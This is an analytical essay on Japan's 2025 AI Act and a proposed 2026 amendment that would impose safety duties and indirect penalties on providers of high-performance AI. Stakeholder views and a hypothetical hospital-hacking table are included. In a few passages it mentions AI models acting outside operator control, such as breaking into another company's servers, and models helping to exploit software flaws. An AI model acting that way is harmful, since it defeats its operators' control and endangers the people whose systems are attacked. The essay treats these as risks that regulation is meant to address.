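The remedy also has limits, because a Japanese expert's opinion can reassure a company about Japanese law but can't decide how a court in Singapore will read its own statute. Legal doubt is also only one reason companies hesitate. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, told the government in January 2025 that many firms were uneasy about AI because of problems such as its unstable quality, which legal precedent can't fix. Murai had said in May 2024 that many people avoided AI because they didn't understand it.

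Still, the Act allows what Matsuo wanted, because the government can issue guidelines and give companies advice and information. CSIS similarly recommends regular official guidance on interpreting the law, evaluating safety and writing contracts along the supply chain. The economy ministry had already published a checklist for AI contracts when the council met in June 2025.

### Criticisms and replies

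The most common complaint about the Act is that the government can't enforce it. At the June 2025 meeting, a council member acknowledged this but argued that it could be an advantage. The member said that officials with strong powers often hesitate to use them when it is unclear whether a company has broken the law, but that without penalties they can raise questions sooner and companies have less reason to be defensive. The member wanted the headquarters to pursue problems that fall between ministries' responsibilities or into legal grey areas.

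This is a good argument about companies that want to stay on friendly terms with the government. It is much weaker for a foreign developer that doesn't care about those relations, which was the case the February 2024 drafters had worried about. It is also hard to reconcile with Matsuo's account of Japanese managers. If a lawyer's "possibly" is enough to make them drop a project, an official's probing questions may have the same effect even without a fine.

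Some objections were about gaps in existing law. At the study group's first meeting, a member raised the use of AI to assess students applying for jobs. An inaccurate or opaque system can damage someone's career without violating privacy law, so the member wanted rules specific to AI. The member also wanted ministries to check whether companies were obeying existing law, and to consider new rules where that law fell short. Another member thought that laws not specific to AI might suit some problems better. The final report added labour law, but this was only a partial answer because it just told readers where to look for protection.

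A member also raised consumer protection, describing many complaints about investment scams in social media advertisements that used AI, and wanted legal controls and remedies for victims. Another replied that fraud and disinformation exist without AI, and that an AI law need not cover all of it. The government was also relying on a separate law that requires large platforms to respond faster to requests to remove harmful content. Faster removal may help, but it does not recover money that victims have already lost.

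A council member from the entertainment business said in June 2025 that copyright rules had not kept up with AI and that creators were anxious about it. Japanese law lets foreign and Japanese companies alike train AI on published works quite freely. The member also wanted the industry to adopt AI faster, with guidelines on rights and better training data. When Matsuo summed up the discussion, he called for "strict" rules on rights, a stronger word than the member had used.

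The usual reply is that copyright law still forbids output that is too similar to an existing work, even if a machine made it. A council member said so in May 2024. This protects an artist whose drawing a model has more or less copied, but not one who objects to the training itself.

The day after the government submitted the bill, the computer scientist Hiromitsu Takagi published *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる* (2025). He had asked Anthropic's model Claude to attack the bill, so the text is weak evidence of what specialists thought. Its main criticism was that the bill mentioned leaks of personal information but had few specific provisions on data protection. The government was separately discussing amendments to the personal information law, which is a reasonable place for such provisions. But a council member warned that those amendments might take years and be out of date by the time they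 arrived.

CSIS, which is otherwise fairly favourable to the Act, criticised the study group for its closed discussions and asked for a more open process with a wider range of participants. However, the group held seven meetings and interviewed fifteen researchers, businesses and others, according to the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*. The group also invited public comments, but officials had already been working on the bill for at least a month by then.

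## The 2026 revision and the proposed duties for high-performance AI

On 27 November 2026, the Japanese government outlined an amendment that would add penalties to the AI Act, which parliament had passed eighteen months earlier without any. The penalties would apply to providers of high-performance AI, meaning models capable enough that misuse or loss of control could do severe harm. The proposal came from a working group under Matsuo's expert panel. Matsuo announced the group in June but does not sit on it.

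### From the first AI Basic Plan to a new working group

The panel first focused on promoting AI. When it discussed an outline of the AI Basic Plan on 4 November 2025, Matsuo called AI the central pillar of Japan's future growth but added that it needed very careful and responsible handling. He said Japan had made the best moves so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025).

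Other members mostly wanted soft law to work better, and the minutes don't show anyone asking for penalties. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo described Japanese AI governance as flexible and not dependent on hard law. She suggested steering investors towards companies that govern their AI well. Naoto Ikegai, the law professor, wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed its guidelines.

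Ema and another member, Yuko Harayama, also disliked the phrase "counter-attack". Ema thought foreigners might misread it, and Harayama thought it cast Japan as a country trying to catch up. Matsuo used the phrase again a month later.

At the next meeting, on 5 December, he praised the compact draft plan and warned against rushing to set numerical targets. He said the government first had to work out how the strategy would make Japanese industry more competitive and who would direct it. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka agreed and said that figures without a basis would damage the policy's credibility. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

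The panel was already discussing a revision on 9 April 2026. Matsuo proposed thinking about the strategy along three axes, as the Cabinet Office recorded in *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026). The first was Japan's relations with the United States, with middle powers and with the Global South. The second was what the government expected of each group at home, from students and start-ups to banks, the media and local authorities. The third was policy instruments, and he wanted the government to develop laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies systematically.

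This was the first time in the panel's published minutes that he named law as part of the strategy, but he did not say what any law should require. He presented all three axes as a way to build a strategy that could win internationally.

By June the government had a draft of the second plan. It centred on "open AI sovereignty" and treated models, data, computing power, chips and networks as one system to strengthen. It also committed the government to keep reviewing its AI rules, including its use of Article 16 of the AI Act, which covers investigations and guidance. Kimi Onoda, then the AI minister, cited a separate government projection of more than 100 trillion yen in public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040.

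Matsuo announced the new working group at the panel's meeting on 26 June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said the risks surrounding AI and cybersecurity had grown, so specialists should discuss the rules on AI. This was a change from April 2024, when his examples of risk were training data and guardrails. But he did not say the group should propose binding duties. The government adopted the second plan in July.

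### Why voluntary rules came to look inadequate

Cyberattacks seem to have changed the discussion most. In April, Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet told the panel that AI was finding and attacking unknown flaws within tens of minutes of a firmware release, which made it hard for people to defend themselves. In June, the government's cybersecurity office reported that AI misuse had dramatically increased the speed and scale of attacks. The office had warned ministries and critical infrastructure operators on 18 May, and the government had published a package of defences called Project YATA-Shield.

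Members also feared losing access to foreign models. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony asked the government to consider what an AI embargo would do to national security. Ren Ito of Sakana AI, drawing on discussions at the G7 summit, wanted Japan to be able to use many different models, so that no country or company would gain much by cutting it off. He did not think Japan had to make everything itself.

In April, Ikegai complained that Article 16 of the Act relied on companies to provide information voluntarily, and asked how the government could make its guidance more effective as AI became part of society's infrastructure. In June he asked for a forum to study the rules intensively. Matsuo announced one at the same meeting, so officials had probably already planned it.

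The government received about 9,000 public comments on the draft plan in five days, roughly twice as many as the study group's report had attracted in four weeks. Onoda said they were mainly about how to make AI trustworthy. Fukuoka suspected that bots had written many of them and wanted technical defences against mass submissions, though the minutes give no evidence for his suspicion. Ema took the concerns about human rights and the environment seriously. If Fukuoka was right, the total is a poor measure of public opinion, but the comments may still reflect worries that real people have.

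### The working group and its drafts

The panel met again on 26 October, mainly to discuss how AI might change government, industry and daily life by 2030. Officials also presented the members and plans of the working groups. According to the Japanese news report *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the Cabinet Office had not published minutes by 9 November, so what Matsuo said there remains unknown. He belongs to a different working group, which will choose indicators for the AI Basic Plan by the end of March 2027. The government expects to adopt a third plan around June.

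Joji Shishido (宍戸常寿), a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group on rules. Three other members, Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, helped write the February 2024 proposal to penalise developers of powerful models, so the return of penalties is not very surprising. The remaining members are the computer scientist Naoaki Okazaki, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA and Miho Naganuma, who represents the business federation Keidanren.

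At the first meeting, on 28 October, an unnamed member said that Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another pointed out that the article's provisions on harm assume that someone's rights have already been violated, so it is unclear whether officials can demand a report when there is only a danger. Members also noted that industry regulation mostly covers the use of AI, leaving a gap around model development and testing. Others were wary of treating every risk as a matter for AI law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

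Two weeks later, on 11 November, officials presented a first draft. They divided AI into models above and below some level of capability, and risks into certain specified ones and all others. They saw a strong need for hard law only where a model above the line posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. (Two ministries plan to update their AI guidelines for businesses in March 2027, with measures for AI agents such as limiting their permissions and stopping them when they malfunction, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026).)

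The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. Officials thought criminal law and industry rules already covered most of what users might do. Providers would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could recommend improvements and, if necessary, order them, with penalties for disobeying an order.

The members received a fuller draft on 18 November, three weeks after their first meeting, and considered it without gathering in person. It named the specified risks as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes its main provisions:

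- A provider is covered if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing severe harm and people in Japan use it to a certain extent. This includes foreign providers. Officials would consider exempting specialised services with little risk.
- Covered providers must take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information.
- Penalties are "indirect". A company that neglects its safety measures does not become punishable at once. It does so if it refuses to report or defies the state's instructions about those measures.
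- AISI gets a larger role, which the draft does not define.

These duties would mostly not apply to companies that only build another firm's AI into their own products, because officials thought the original provider was better placed to make the AI safe. That should reassure the nervous project managers Matsuo described in 2024. The draft also rejected regulating AI development or use as such and kept the national policy of promoting both. The government is also working to ease rules that hinder AI use, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

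The working group met again on 27 November, the day the outline of the amendment came out. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) credits the outline to the government's "artificial intelligence strategy panel", which is Matsuo's, but the article's photograph shows the working group.

*日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays more detail from Kyodo News about the safety measures. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent it from taking unexpected actions, such as breaking into another company's servers. If a provider's measures were inadequate, the government would first issue a recommendation, then an order, and would impose a penalty only if the provider still refused to comply. People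 and companies that only use AI would not face penalties.

The server requirement concerns the danger of a model acting outside its operator's control. Matsuo did not discuss that danger at the 2024 roundtable, but Japanese law would now address it.

*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a longer version of Jiji's report, says the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. The government has yet to set the thresholds for capability and number of users in Japan that will determine which models the law covers. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison. These figures need confirmation, because neither Jiji nor Kyodo gives them and the draft of 18 November had none.

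None of these news reports quotes Matsuo on the drafts. He may have commented elsewhere, so this is not evidence that he supports or opposes them. His seat on SoftBank's board gives him an interest in the outcome, since Jiji wrote that the duties were apparently aimed at Anthropic and OpenAI, and SoftBank has invested in OpenAI. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops language models, was also one of the six firms that gave evidence to the working group on 11 November. Someone else chairs that group, which probably reduces any conflict of interest.

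### An example: a foreign model that helps hackers

Suppose a foreign company with many users in Japan offers a very capable model there. A security firm in Tokyo discovers that the model will write working attacks on hospital software for anyone who asks.

| Situation | Under the 2025 Act | Under the proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used the flaw yet | The government can collect information and give advice | The company already has a duty to make the model refuse such requests |
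| Officials ask how the company tested the model, and it does not answer | They cannot compel an answer | They can demand a report, and refusal can bring a penalty |
| Hackers use the model to shut down a hospital | The government can analyse the case; the police can pursue the hackers under other laws | The same, and the company must report the incident |
| The company's safeguards remain poor | The government can offer guidance | The government can recommend changes and then order them |
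| The company ignores the government | The Act sets no penalty | Defying an order can bring a penalty |

The amendment would make the biggest difference before anyone attacks a hospital. Under the 2025 Act, officials might hear about the danger from the security firm but learn nothing more. The amendment would let them require an answer while there was still time to act.

If AI can exploit a new flaw within an hour, a procedure that begins with a recommendation could finish long after the damage is done. At the first meeting, a member raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate punishment, but neither is among the provisions 日本時事新聞 lists from the later draft.

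The duties would also be hard to enforce against some foreign companies. A large developer that wants Japanese customers will probably obey an order, but a company with no office or assets in Japan may ignore a fine. If the company has published the model's weights, hackers who have downloaded them can keep using the model whatever the company does. The working group also discussed open-weight models whose developers are unknown, in which case there may be no one to whom the government can issue an order.

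Another problem with the test of use in Japan is that it measures how much business a provider does there, which has little to do with how much harm its model could do. A hacker in another country could attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses, and the model's provider might fall outside the law. Officials had sensible reasons for the test, since a Japanese law needs some connection with Japan and a company has to be able to tell whether it is covered.

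### The case for and against the duties

The best argument for the duties is that companies have already refused to cooperate. The draft of 18 November mentions that some did not help with investigations under Article 16, but it does not name the companies or the investigations. In June 2025 a member of Matsuo's old council had argued that companies would be less defensive if the law had no penalties, but evidently that did not work with all of them. If the government published the cases, it would be much easier to judge how serious the problem is, since a refusal by a leading developer matters far more than one by a small firm.

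The proposal also looks less unusual beside foreign law, since the European Union and California already impose duties on developers of the largest models. The maximum fines are 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU, and a million dollars in California, according to 日本時事新聞. A developer that already complies with those laws should find a similar Japanese law fairly cheap to follow.

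Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, with government supervision, incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to count in several countries, and asked Japan to accept reports under the Hiroshima AI Process as part of a company's legal duty. That would give those reports some legal force, but the OECD does not verify them, so Japan would still need its own way to check them.

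Google was more sceptical. It warned against rigid rules for the most advanced AI and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would keep paperwork down but give up much of what the new law is for, because officials in the hospital example would hear from the company only after the attack.

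Google's other request is more persuasive. It asked that safety standards apply regardless of a company's size or nationality or whether its model is open-weight. SB Intuitions likewise feared that domestic firms would carry the burden if the law could not reach providers and servers abroad. The draft covers foreign providers, but this answers the objection only if the government can enforce the rules against them. The draft also includes commitments to consider trade secrets and avoid duplicate reporting, as several companies had asked.

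The most difficult practical question may be which models the duties should cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, while California's threshold is ten times higher. A member of the working group expected models to need less computation over time and thought Japan should measure capabilities as well. Capability is closer to what the government cares about, but a company can count its calculations much more easily than it can predict what a finished model will be able to do. A vague test would create for developers the kind of uncertainty that Matsuo blamed for making Japanese companies drop AI projects. AISI could reduce that uncertainty by testing models and publishing its methods, if it has enough staff.

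Foreign developers might also respond by withholding their best models from Japan. Ito and Kitano were already worried about losing access in June, months before the working group proposed penalties, and a law aimed at those suppliers could increase the risk. The amendment's modest design reduces it. A cooperative company would face reports and perhaps a recommendation, and it could avoid penalties by answering officials and following their orders. The risk would grow if Japan demanded tests or documents that no other country required, which is a good reason to align the details with foreign law.
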